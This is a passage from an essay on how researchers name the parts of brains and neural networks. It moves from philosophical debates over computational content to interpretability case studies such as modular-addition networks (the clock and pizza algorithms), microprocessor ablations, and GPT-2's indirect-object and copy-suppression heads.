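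Egan also thinks use matters, writing that a state has its cognitive content only because the device uses it in ways that help with the task. The remaining disagreement is whether use merely justifies a theorist's choice of words or makes the content a fact about the system. Matthen has a strong case for people and spheres, partly because people can also check by touch. Someone who expects a shape to roll, picks it up and finds it flat has corrected a mistake about spheres. A frog that keeps snapping at pellets gives no such sign that it took them for flies. So a label taken from the subject matter is better supported when the system has a second way to tell the real thing from imitations and changes its behaviour accordingly.

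Others doubt that Egan's argument proves as much as she claims. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (2025) argues that content has a real explanatory role in some parts of neuroscience. Mazviita Chirimuuta, in *A "Left Sellarsian" Response to a "Right Sellarsian" Proposal*, objects that scientific explanations of this kind admit only causal relations to begin with, so the absence of meanings from them is not a discovery and gives no reason to doubt the ordinary idea that people's thoughts are about things.

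### Harding's criteria for language models

The same dispute arises over language models, where researchers say that a pattern of activations represents a plural noun, a colour or a city. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets out three criteria that the philosopher Harding proposed in 2023 for deciding when a pattern represents a linguistic property such as grammatical number:

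- Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
- Use: the model draws on that information in performing its task.
- Misrepresentation: the pattern could, in principle, be wrong about the property.

Cameron Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives an exact measure of the first. The information that a state R carries about a property z is

$$I(R,z) = H(R) - H(R\mid z)$$

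where H(R) is the average surprise at learning the value of R, and H(R | z) is what remains of that surprise for someone who already knows z. Suppose half of all sentences have a plural subject, and a component is active on exactly those sentences. H(R) is then 1 bit and H(R | z) is 0, so the component carries 1 bit about number. If it were active on a random half, it would carry none.

Something can carry information about a thing without representing it. Yetman's example is a street map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets and also about the ink the printer had in stock. The map represents the streets to a traveller who uses it to find the way, but a person who only mops up spilt milk with it is not using its information about the streets. Harding and Yetman therefore both hold that something is a representation only if the information it carries is used. Yetman also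 repeats the philosopher William Ramsey's warning that calling every causal step between input and output a representation makes the word meaningless.

Resemblances between a model's activations and things in the world are just as easy to find. Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, discusses experiments in which language models' activations for colour words mirrored, to a modest degree, the similarities between the colours themselves. He warns that this could be a coincidence, or a by-product of some other structure that better explains the model's behaviour, such as the way people use colour words in text. The match supports the label "colour" only if it helps explain why the model succeeds at something.

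Harding's third criterion separates a label from a list of whatever activates a component. Suppose a component is active on "the keys", "the dogs" and "the bus", and the model then writes "the bus are late". If the component represents plural subjects, it misrepresents "the bus", but if it represents words that end in s, it is correct and later steps misuse its output. This sentence alone doesn't show which account is right, just as a single pellet doesn't show what the frog's state represents. Other inputs can help. For example, if the component is inactive on "the children", it probably doesn't represent plural subjects.

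The criteria are therefore better at rejecting labels than at choosing one. Several related properties may carry information, and an experiment can separate them only on inputs where they differ. Egan could accept all three criteria as standards for a good gloss, while Matthen could take the second as part of what gives a state its content. A researcher deciding whether to publish a label would run the same experiments on either view.

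### Whether the mathematics is literally true

Michael Kirchhoff, in his *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, argues that Egan's mathematical descriptions are no more literal than her glosses. The Laplacian of a Gaussian is a filter that takes in a smooth, noise-free pattern of light, extends over an infinite area and gives infinitely precise answers. No group of neurons does any of this. Physicists use the ideal gas law without believing that the molecules of a real gas exert no forces on one another, and he thinks neuroscientists should treat the filter the same way. The formula would then be part of the scientists' model and not of the brain.

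Egan, in *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, answers that the description can be approximately true of the brain, which is all that scientific descriptions usually achieve. She adds that every physical device is noisy, so Kirchhoff's argument would also imply that laptops do not compute. Corey Maley, in *Comments on The Idealized Mind*, extends this to ordinary measurement. If someone uses a plant's measured growth rate to predict its height next week, the numbers are idealised too, yet the plant does grow. In a later exchange, Kirchhoff says that he does not much mind whether laptops compute and that his concern is biology. He also insists that a system can be interpretable as computing a function without actually computing it. Egan asks what computing a function could require beyond a causal organisation that fits the function.

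The infinite area, at least, is a harmless idealisation. At 5σ from the centre, the filter's weight is less than one twenty-thousandth of its central value, so a finite patch of cells could come very close to the formula. Noise matters more, because it can shift a zero-crossing or create a false one. "Approximately true" is a useful answer when we know how large the errors are and on which inputs they occur.

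The same data may fit more than one formula. Marr and Hildreth compared their filter with one that researchers had inferred from experiments on human vision. The inferred filter was the difference between a narrow Gaussian and a wide one. The two filters have nearly the same shape, and the experiments, accurate to about 10 per cent, could probably not distinguish them. Some artificial networks also have competing mathematical descriptions, even though every weight is known.

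### One gate, two functions

A simple electronic gate raises a different difficulty. Its output voltage is high when both input voltages are high, and low otherwise. Engineers usually let a high voltage stand for 1 and a low one for 0, but they could do the reverse.

| Input A | Input B | Output | If high is 1 | If high is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
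| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The same gate computes AND on the first reading and OR on the second. AND gives 1 only when both inputs are 1, while OR gives 1 when at least one input is 1. If each input comes from a sensor that is high when a car door is closed, a high output means that both doors are closed, and a low output means that at least one is open. The driver can rely on either description.

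In Egan's (2018) terms, a realization function sorts the gate's physical states into high and low, and an interpretation function assigns numbers to them. The gate's causes and effects determine the first function but not the second. Oron Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, argues more generally that computation and content may be more closely linked than she allows. The gate illustrates this concern, because "AND" appears to depend on what the voltages stand for. Egan can reply that the gate computes both logical functions, each under its own code, but then a mathematical name is incomplete without the code.

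Some names depend on the code more than others. Matthen describes retinal cells that are excited by light at the centre and inhibited by light around it, which is the opposite of the signs in Marr and Hildreth's formula. Reversing every sign doesn't move the zero-crossings, so "finds zero-crossings" still applies after a change of code that would turn AND into OR.

### What a mathematical name has to add

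Mathematical names are also too easily true. With enough freedom in assigning numbers to states, almost any object fits some function. Egan accepts that one could interpret a visual system as calculating the batting averages of the New York Mets, but she does not think this matters, because that interpretation would not explain how anyone sees. She requires the mapping in a mathematical description to hold over a sufficient range of inputs. A mapping can fail this test only if the code that assigns numbers to states is fixed beforehand, because a sceptic who chooses a new code after seeing each output can always match the batting averages.

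An artificial neuron's general function is known from its design. "Weighted sum and threshold" describes any unit that switches on when its sum passes some value, so it doesn't distinguish one such unit from another, just as "kernel smoothing" doesn't distinguish attention heads. For example, a unit that adds two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and switches on when the total is above 1.5 computes AND. If the threshold is lowered to 0.5, it computes OR. The general description fits both units, so "AND" and "OR" are the useful names because they tell the units apart.

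"Laplacian of a Gaussian" is informative for the same reason. It also describes a weighted sum, with weights that change sign at a definite distance and add up to zero. A reader who knows this can predict that the filter will not respond to uniform light or to shading that changes at a steady rate. Egan says that researchers choose such descriptions from a toolbox of functions they already understand, and she admits that this choice is a practical one. So human interests shape both kinds of name, but a reader can use the mathematical one to make predictions that do not depend on what the inputs are about.

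Names such as "AND" depend on which values the inputs can take. A unit that adds its two inputs and switches on when the sum exceeds 1.5 computes AND if each input is either 0 or 1. But if one input rises to 2 while the other stays at 0, the unit switches on with only one input active. Anyone who relies on the name has to know that it applies only to inputs of 0 and 1.

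## Systems whose workings can be checked in full

Researchers who name a part of a network usually cannot independently check whether the name is right. They can in a few systems, either because engineers designed every part or because the task is so simple that researchers can write the solution as a formula and compare it with the weights. Some standard naming methods give wrong answers in some of these systems, and in others several names are right at once.

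### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the usual methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an early Atari games console. Engineers had already photographed the chip, worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, and written a simulator that tracks the state of each one. Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall in the simulator. It was too slow for anyone to play the games, so the "behaviour" they studied was ten seconds of each game starting up.

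They disabled the transistors one at a time, by forcing each one to stay on, and checked whether the processor still drew the first frame of each game.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(These published counts add up to 3,511, which is one too many.)

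Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that some of the 186 transistors are Donkey Kong transistors, though a neuroscientist might well name a cell after a task if an animal needed it for only that one of three. The transistors carry out simple operations that any program can use. A full adder, for example, is a circuit that adds three binary digits, one from each of the two numbers being added and one carried from the previous column. If the digits are 1, 1 and 0, it outputs 0 and carries 1.

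Forcing on one transistor in an adder can stop one game without affecting the others, because it makes no difference at moments when the transistor would have been on anyway. If only Donkey Kong requires the transistor to be off during startup, only Donkey Kong will fail. The experiment correctly shows what happened to three games, but the name "Donkey Kong transistor" also implies that a fourth game would start normally. Somebody who knew the transistor was part of an adder would have no reason to expect that.

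No transistor in the processor could be dedicated to Donkey Kong, because the game is a program in a separate memory. A trained network's weights, however, have to contain both its general operations and whatever it needs for particular tasks, so a component could serve a single task. The chip experiment shows that ablations on three tasks are not enough to establish that a component serves only one.

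Recording activity instead of disabling parts led to similar mistakes. Jonas and Kording plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the latest pixel. A few switched on much more often at some brightness levels than at others, much like neurons that scientists describe as tuned to brightness. None of the five they present has a direct role in setting that pixel's brightness. The pattern probably came from differences between stages of the game.

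Jonas and Kording think the ablations would have been more informative if the processor had only repeated one mathematical operation. Networks trained on a single operation allow a similar experiment.

### Edge detectors trained without edges

Knowing what excites a part can mislead researchers even when the network has only one task. Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, trained a network to infer a surface's curvature from the shading in its image. At each point, a surface curves most in one direction and least in the direction at right angles to it. A straight-sided drinking glass, for example, curves most around its circumference and not at all from top to bottom.

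The network described in notes for the *1987 Short Course on Computational Neuroscience* had 122 input units, which applied the Laplacian of a Gaussian, the same filter as in Marr and Hildreth's theory. These fed 27 hidden units (units between input and output), which fed 24 output units. The output units jointly encoded the size and direction of the two curvatures. The training set contained 2,000 images of smooth surfaces lit from different directions. After about 40,000 presentations, the correlation between the outputs and the correct values was 0.9.

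Most of the hidden units responded best to a strip of light at a particular angle with darkness beside it. Neuroscientists commonly call cells in the visual cortex with this response pattern edge or bar detectors. But the training images contained no sharp boundaries, and the network used these units to measure curvature.

The units' outgoing connections gave a better idea of what they contributed. Some units distinguished mainly between directions of greatest curvature, while others separated convex surfaces from concave ones. A few with circular patterns separated the larger curvature from the smaller. The same three types appeared in many training runs with different random starting weights. Lehky and Sejnowski call a unit's connections to later units its "projective field", by analogy with its receptive field, the pattern of inputs that drives it. They argue that researchers need to know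 both fields to find out what a neuron does.

A sharp edge at the right angle would still excite one of these hidden units, so "responds to edges" is a true description of the unit, but it is false as a statement of what the unit does for the network. The experiment shows that the receptive fields of cells in the visual cortex are compatible with measuring curvature as well as with finding edges, though it doesn't prove that the cells measure curvature.

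The projective fields were easy to interpret here because the researchers had decided in advance what each output unit would represent. In a deep network, a unit usually sends its output to other units whose roles are equally unknown. Even in this small network, some hidden units had irregular patterns and may have been interpretable only in combination.

### Addition on a circle

The most thoroughly studied single-operation networks learn modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. If p is 7, for example, 5 + 4 gives 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on this task with p = 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network quickly memorised those pairs but learned to answer the rest only after about 10,000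 passes through the training data, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

The network had learned to add by rotating around a circle. Suppose the numbers from 0 to p − 1 sit evenly around a circle, with a at the angle 2πa/p. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and a complete turn has no effect, just as adding p has no effect on a remainder. The numbers can also go around in steps of k places, which puts a at 2πka/p. Here k is called the frequency. For each candidate answer c, the network computes a logit that is approximately a weighted sum of cosines. With equal weights, it is

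$$S(c)=\sum_{k}\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when its angle is a whole number of turns. If c is the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of p, so every term equals 1. If c is wrong, a + b − c is not a multiple of p. Neither is k(a + b − c), because p is prime and k lies between 1 and p − 1, so every term is less than 1. The sum is therefore largest only at the right answer.

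For p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, the values are as follows.

| Frequency | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 | c = 4 | c = 5 | c = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| k = 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The wrong answers all score −0.5 because of a cancellation. If d = a + b − c is not a multiple of p, arrows of length 1 at the angles 2πkd/p, for k from 0 to p − 1, are evenly spaced around the circle and sum to zero. Their horizontal components therefore also sum to zero. The arrow for k = 0 contributes 1 to that sum. The others contribute 2S, where S is the sum of one cosine from each pair k and p − k, since both members of a pair have the same cosine. So 1 + 2S = 0, which gives S = −0.5.

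One frequency would be enough if the arithmetic were exact. But with p = 113, the best wrong answer at any single frequency scores about 0.998, against 1 for the right answer, so a tiny error could change the result. The network of Nanda and colleagues uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights on these five, the right answer scores 5 and the closest wrong answers, which are off by 16, score about 2.59.

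The network also needs a way to get the cosine of a sum from two separate numbers. Writing w for 2πk/p, the identities are

$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\,\cos wb-\sin wa\,\sin wb$$

$$\sin w(a+b)=\sin wa\,\cos wb+\cos wa\,\sin wb$$

$$\cos w(a+b-c)=\cos w(a+b)\cos wc+\sin w(a+b)\sin wc$$

The embedding, which turns each number into a vector, supplies the sines and cosines of a and b. The attention and neuron layers compute the products on the right of the first two lines, and the final matrix applies the third line. Nanda and colleagues call this procedure Fourier multiplication.

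### How the ablations support the name

Some of the evidence is how closely the formula fits the network. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency explained more than 85 per cent of the variation. A weighted sum of cosines at the five frequencies explained 95 per cent of the variation in the logits. But a close fit could still miss the part of the activity that matters, so Nanda and colleagues also changed the network and measured its loss. The loss is the average negative log probability that the network assigns to the right answer, and guessing at random among 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73.

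| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the activations of the 433 neurons with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the 10 directions in the neuron layer that carry the five frequencies | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those 10 directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |

Removing everything the formula leaves out slightly improved the network's performance, and removing what it includes made the network worse than guessing. This is much stronger than the evidence for a Donkey Kong transistor, because the formula predicts what the rest of the network will do without each part. The researchers could also test every possible input, whereas in most networks a part's name has to apply to inputs that nobody has tried.

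All the parts of this network help it add modulo 113, so naming them by task doesn't distinguish them, but naming them by mathematical function does. For example, 44 neurons work with frequency 14, and their outputs affect the logits only through the sine and cosine at that frequency. Two of the four attention heads help compute products of sines and cosines, while the other two make the embeddings larger.

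The formula also described part of the network before the network's answers to new pairs showed that it had learned to add. Nanda and colleagues tracked training by removing the five frequencies from the logits and measuring how much worse the network did on its training pairs. This effect began to grow after about 1,400 passes, as the network came to rely less on memorised answers. The circuit had formed by about 9,400 passes, when the network still did badly on new pairs. Grokking came afterwards, as the training procedure, which favours small weights, removed the memorised answers.

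### Clock and pizza

Other networks learn the same task in a different way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two networks on addition modulo 59. One was an ordinary one-layer transformer. In the other, they fixed the attention weights so that every position counted equally, which prevented attention from helping to multiply a's sines and cosines by b's. Both networks placed the numbers on circles and learned to add correctly.

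The ordinary transformer used Fourier multiplication, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock algorithm because it adds angles like the hours on a dial. The network with fixed attention averaged the two points instead. Their average is the midpoint of the line between them:

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle. The later layers only have to pick out the right line, or equivalently the right pair of opposite pizza slices. The difference a − b affects how far the midpoint is from the centre. At each frequency, the two algorithms produce different logits:

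$$Q_{\text{clock}}=\cos w(a+b-c)$$

$$Q_{\text{pizza}}=\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c)$$

The extra factor is the same for every c, so unless it is zero, both formulas rank the answers in the same order. They differ in how strongly they favour the right one. With p = 7 and k = 1, three pairs that sum to 2 give these logits for the right answer:

| Pair | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
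| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 and 4 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 6 and 3 | 1 | 0.22 |

The pizza algorithm does worst when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On a twelve-hour dial, the centre is the midpoint of both 1 and 7 and 2 and 8, although the first pair sums to 8 and the second to 10. When the modulus is a prime p, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs have very small logits. Using several circles helps, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another.

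Zhong and colleagues tested which formula fitted the network with fixed attention by keeping one circle of its embedding at a time. The pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the logits, and the clock formula about 75 per cent. If nobody had thought of the pizza formula, 75 per cent might have looked like reasonable support for the label "clock".

With only one circle left, this network's accuracy fell to zero for certain values of a − b, as the pizza formula predicts. The ordinary transformer's accuracy did not depend on a − b. So the two names imply different errors when a network is damaged, even though the intact networks give the same answers.

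The network with fixed attention also contained circles that contributed little to its final predictions. Three of them had the right spacing to handle the pairs that the main three circles handle badly, but on their own they gave only 16.7 per cent accuracy. Zhong and colleagues suspect that these circles are left over from early in training, when they were useful. A researcher who looked only at the embedding would have given them the same name as the main three.

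Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with settings between fixed and ordinary attention. Most networks with circular embeddings were clearly one type or the other, but some may combine the two, with certain circles working as clocks and others as pizzas. Many networks had no circles at all, which is a larger problem for both names. Among one-layer transformers that answered every validation question correctly, only 34 per cent passed a strict test for circular embeddings. In networks with two to four layers, the figure was between 6 and 12 per cent. Some of the networks that failed the test arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left these networks to be analysed in later work.

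### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

"Pizza" is a name for the whole procedure and doesn't describe how the neurons carry it out. The midpoint lies at half the angle of the sum, so the neurons have to double the midpoint's angle. Zhong and colleagues point out that they could do this approximately by computing |cos t| − |sin t|, which differs from cos 2t by at most about 0.17. ReLU neurons can easily compute absolute values. The circuits Zhong and colleagues found in real networks were more complicated.

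Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explain the neuron layer of a pizza network as a form of numerical integration. Suppose the midpoint is at distance r from the centre and in direction θ, and that a neuron responds most strongly to direction φ. Its activation is then ReLU(r cos(θ − φ)). If there were a neuron for every possible φ, and each had an output weight of cos 2φ, their total would be

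$$\int_0^{2\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(r\cos(\theta-\varphi)\big)\cos 2\varphi\,d\varphi=\frac{2r}{3}\cos 2\theta$$

The midpoint can be in the direction w(a + b)/2 or in the opposite direction, but doubling the angle removes the difference. The result is therefore proportional to r cos w(a + b), as the pizza formula requires. A real network has a limited number of neurons, so it approximates the area under the curve with rectangles, one for each neuron.

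The approximation with absolute values is the crudest version of this sum. It uses four neurons, at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and their total is exactly r(|cos θ| − |sin θ|). With twelve evenly spaced neurons and output weights scaled to match the integral, the largest error when r = 1 is about 0.05, compared with a maximum of about 0.67 for the integral.

"Numerical integration" and "pizza" are compatible names. In McClamrock's terms, doubling the angle is one step in the pizza algorithm and also a separate problem, which the neuron layer solves by numerical integration. Viewing the layer as integrating also explains why the neurons' preferred directions should be spread around the circle, which a separate formula for each neuron would not show. But "numerical integration" can only describe a group of neurons, since a single neuron does not integrate anything.

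### Matrices or cosets

Fourier multiplication depends on angles, so it cannot directly explain networks trained on operations where order matters. For example, five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways. Carrying out two rearrangements in a row gives another rearrangement, and the result usually depends on which comes first. These 120 rearrangements form what mathematicians call a group.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a more general account called group composition via representations. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each member of the group in such a way that multiplying matrices matches combining members. On this account, the logit for an answer c is

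$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big)$$

where tr is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. If c is the right answer, the three matrices multiply to the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace for matrices that preserve lengths. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations of the plane and the trace is 2 cos w(a + b − c). The clock formula is therefore a special case.

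In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander and colleagues studied networks trained on rearrangements and concluded instead that the networks detect membership of cosets. A coset is a subgroup shifted by a fixed member of the group. For example, the 24 rearrangements of five objects that move the first object to third place form a coset. If b moves the first object to third place and a moves the third to fifth, then b followed by a moves the first to fifth. This rules out 96 of the 120 possible answers, and a few more facts of the same kind identify the right one.

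The two accounts are hard to separate because the same activation can support both. One can write a rearrangement as a 5 × 5 table of zeros and ones, with a 1 in row 3 of column 1 if the first object moves to third place. These tables form a representation of the group. A neuron that detects the coset in the example therefore also responds to one entry of a representation matrix, so finding matrix entries among the activations is not enough to show that the network multiplies matrices.

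In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tried to combine the earlier explanations and test the result more strictly. They used their explanation to prove that a network must reach a certain accuracy, with less computation than trying every input. The proof guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks trained on rearrangements of five objects. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantees. A proof of this kind can show that a description leaves out something the network needs, even when the description fits the activations well.

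### Work since 2025

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* proposes one name for many of these solutions. In earlier studies of modular addition, one-layer networks without attention used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, while one-layer transformers used far fewer. The paper describes their common strategy as an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. In the exact theorem, because 15 is 3 times 5, the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 identify any number from 0 to 14. A prime modulus cannot be split into smaller factors, but each frequency still narrows down the answer, and several together identify it.

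This name would apply to both clock and pizza networks, and it explains why a network uses several frequencies. But because it covers both, it cannot be used to predict that a pizza network will make more mistakes than a clock network on nearly opposite numbers when only one circle is left. A researcher comparing many networks may prefer the general name, but predicting the effects of an ablation requires the specific one.

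*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) also reports a small set of Fourier frequencies in recurrent networks, which process inputs one at a time and update an internal state after each. This makes it less likely that the frequencies are a side effect of attention. However, these networks only do addition, while a large language model also does many other tasks and may add by combining a rough estimate of the total with an exact last digit.

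*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how frequencies arise during the training of two-layer networks as a lottery. Some parts of a network start with random weights that give them an advantage, and training strengthens those parts. On this explanation, which frequencies a network uses depends partly on chance. "Frequency-14 neuron" can be an accurate name in one network, while another that uses the same algorithm may have no such neuron.

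### Networks built from a known algorithm

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by choosing the algorithm first and then building a network that follows it. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small network for a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The network receives two pairs of items and has to report whether the pairs are of the same kind, meaning that the items match within both pairs or differ within both.

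Its first layer has the same two neurons as the invoice network, once for each pair. For inputs x₁ to x₄, these neurons provide the distances D₁ = |x₁ − x₂| and D₂ = |x₃ − x₄|. With suitable weights in the later layers, the output is

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(|D_1-D_2|-0.99\,(D_1+D_2)\big)$$

and an output of zero means that the pairs match. If every input is 0 or 1, the network is always right. When both pairs differ, for example, the formula gives ReLU(0 − 1.98) = 0. When only one differs, it gives 0.01.

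Because all the weights are known, anyone can work out exactly when the label "detects matching pairs" is wrong. If the inputs can be any numbers, it is wrong whenever both pairs differ but one distance is less than about a two-hundredth of the other. With D₁ = 5 and D₂ = 0.01, the output is about 0.03, which is read as only one pair differing. A researcher who tested the network only on zeros and ones would have missed this.

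The parts of trained networks are harder to label. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that learned the same task from examples. Researchers could not match any set of its neurons to the step "the first two items are the same". They found the step only after rotating the activation space, so the label applied to directions rather than neurons. However, researchers have to limit which transformations they allow, because without limits almost any network that solves a task can be matched to any algorithm for it.

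Tracr, a program by Lindner and colleagues (2023), builds such networks automatically. A researcher writes a short program, for instance to sort a list or count how often each token occurs, and Tracr converts it into the weights of a transformer. Another researcher can then apply a method for finding or naming components and compare the result with the original program. Compiled networks are unusually neat, which weakens these tests. Tracr normally gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, and the network contains nothing unrelated to the program.

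Gupta and colleagues (2024) created InterpBench, a collection of more realistic test networks, by training transformers to follow a chosen algorithm. During training, they patched activations, a step known as an interchange intervention, and adjusted the weights until each patch changed the output as it should under the algorithm. They also trained the parts outside the intended circuit to have no effect on the output. The resulting weights look more like those of ordinary networks, and the researchers still know which components belong to the circuit.

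A method that fails on these networks is unlikely to be reliable on a large language model. Success is weaker evidence, because the builders made each network follow an algorithm people can state, which ordinary training does not guarantee. The known answers also concern operations more than subject matter. If a programmer names a Tracr variable "sentiment" when it only counts exclamation marks, the compiled component will count them correctly, but its label in the answer key will be wrong.

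## Attention heads named on one task and then studied on others

Researchers have no list of correct answers to check component names against in a language model trained on ordinary text. But a name chosen while studying one task implies something about how the component will behave on other tasks, and researchers can test that. They have done so for several attention heads in GPT-2 Small, a 144-head model that OpenAI released in 2019.

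### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-2 Small on unfinished sentences. One of them begins "When John and Mary went to the store" and breaks off after "Mary gave a bottle of milk to". The sensible next word is "John", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3 per cent of the time. The average gap between the two logits was 3.56, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the repeated one.

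The task can be solved by listing the names, crossing out any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that together do roughly this. Working backwards from the logits, they replaced each head's output with its output on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, and let the change reach only one chosen later part of the model. If the gap between the two names' logits shrank, the head was contributing to the answer through that part. They then looked at where the important heads attended and named them.

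| Name | What the heads do in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "Mary", attend to the first "Mary" and pass on its position |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | At the last word, attend to the second "Mary" and make the name movers attend less to "Mary" |
| Name mover heads | At the last word, attend to "John" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | At the last word, attend to "John" and lower its logit |

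The evidence for these names varies. Wang and colleagues also ran the duplicate token heads on random tokens, and the heads still attended to earlier copies of the current token, so their name holds even outside sentences. For the name movers, they calculated from the weights which tokens each head would promote if it attended only to a particular name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. This is good evidence that the heads copy names, but the test used only names, so it could not show whether they also copy other words.

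"S-inhibition" describes an effect in this one task. To find out what the heads pass on, Wang and colleagues patched in their outputs from altered sentences. The heads turned out to carry two signals, one for which word is the subject and one for where it first occurs. The gap between the logits was approximately

$$2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$$

P is 1 if the position signal is the original one and −1 if it points to the other name. T is 1 for the original word, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name. If only the position signal is reversed, the formula gives −1.32, compared with a measured value of −0.99, and the model prefers the wrong name. So these heads mainly pass on a position, which has little to do with grammatical subjects.

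The whole circuit is also named after a task, "indirect object identification", which suggests that it finds indirect objects. The three-step procedure suggests something narrower, that it finds the name that occurs only once. These descriptions imply different results for passages in which both names occur twice. In one such passage, John and Mary go to the store, a second sentence mentions that Mary had a good day, and the model has to name the person John then gave milk to. GPT-2 Small ranked the wrong name above the right one in 23 per cent of passages like this, compared with 0.4 per cent when the extra sentence repeated the giver's name instead. Wang and colleagues admit that somebody could have thought of these passages without knowing the circuit. They also did not fully explain what the heads do on them, since the S-inhibition heads attended to the extra "Mary" as well.

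The list of named heads is incomplete too. When Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside the circuit with its average, 87 per cent of the logit gap remained. But when they removed certain sets of heads from both the circuit and the whole model, the circuit's gap and the model's gap differed by as much as 3.09, nearly the size of the original gap. Removing all three name movers from the model reduced the gap by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over. Wang and colleagues called eight of these "backup name movers", although only four behaved much like name movers before the removal.

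### Renaming L10H7

Two of the heads, L10H7 (layer 10, head 7) and L11H10, lowered the logit of the right answer. Wang and colleagues named them negative name movers and guessed that they help the model hedge, which would reduce its loss when it is wrong. The name accurately described what the heads did to names in this task, but it did not specify when they would act or on which words.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied L10H7 on OpenWebText, an open-source imitation of GPT-2's training data, and gave its operation a new name. Copy suppression has three steps:

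1. Earlier layers predict a token that has already occurred in the text.
2. The head detects this prediction and attends to the earlier occurrence.
3. The head lowers the token's logit.

For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. Suppose "love" and "war" are the only possible next tokens, with logits of 3 and 2.5. If the head subtracts 1 from the logit of "love" and leaves the logit of "war" unchanged, the probability of "war" rises from 0.38 to 0.62.

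The indirect-object task is a special case of what L10H7 does. The name movers predict "John", which occurs earlier in the sentence, so L10H7 suppresses it. McDougall and colleagues tested this by replacing what the name movers send to the negative heads with activations from sentences about unrelated people. L10H7 then attended almost equally to the two names. It had been responding to the prediction, which was a name because of the task. On ordinary text, L10H7 suppresses "Adobe" after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", where the next word is "passwords".

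The new name also helps explain why later parts of the model compensated when Wang and colleagues removed the name movers. Without them, nothing predicts "John" as strongly, so the negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues estimate that the two negative heads account for 39 per cent of this compensation. Backup heads account for much of the rest. They normally attend less to a name once the name movers have copied it, so removing the name movers makes them attend to it more.

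A researcher who had first studied L10H7 on repeated text might have given it a third name. When a sequence of random tokens occurs twice, most copying heads help the model predict the repetition, but a few make that prediction worse. Of all the heads in GPT-2 Small, L10H7 ranked highest both for this "anti-induction" and for suppressing the correct name in the indirect-object task.

### Evidence from the weights

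An attention head has one set of weights that determines where it attends and another that determines what it writes. McDougall and colleagues examined the two sets separately for every token in GPT-2's vocabulary.

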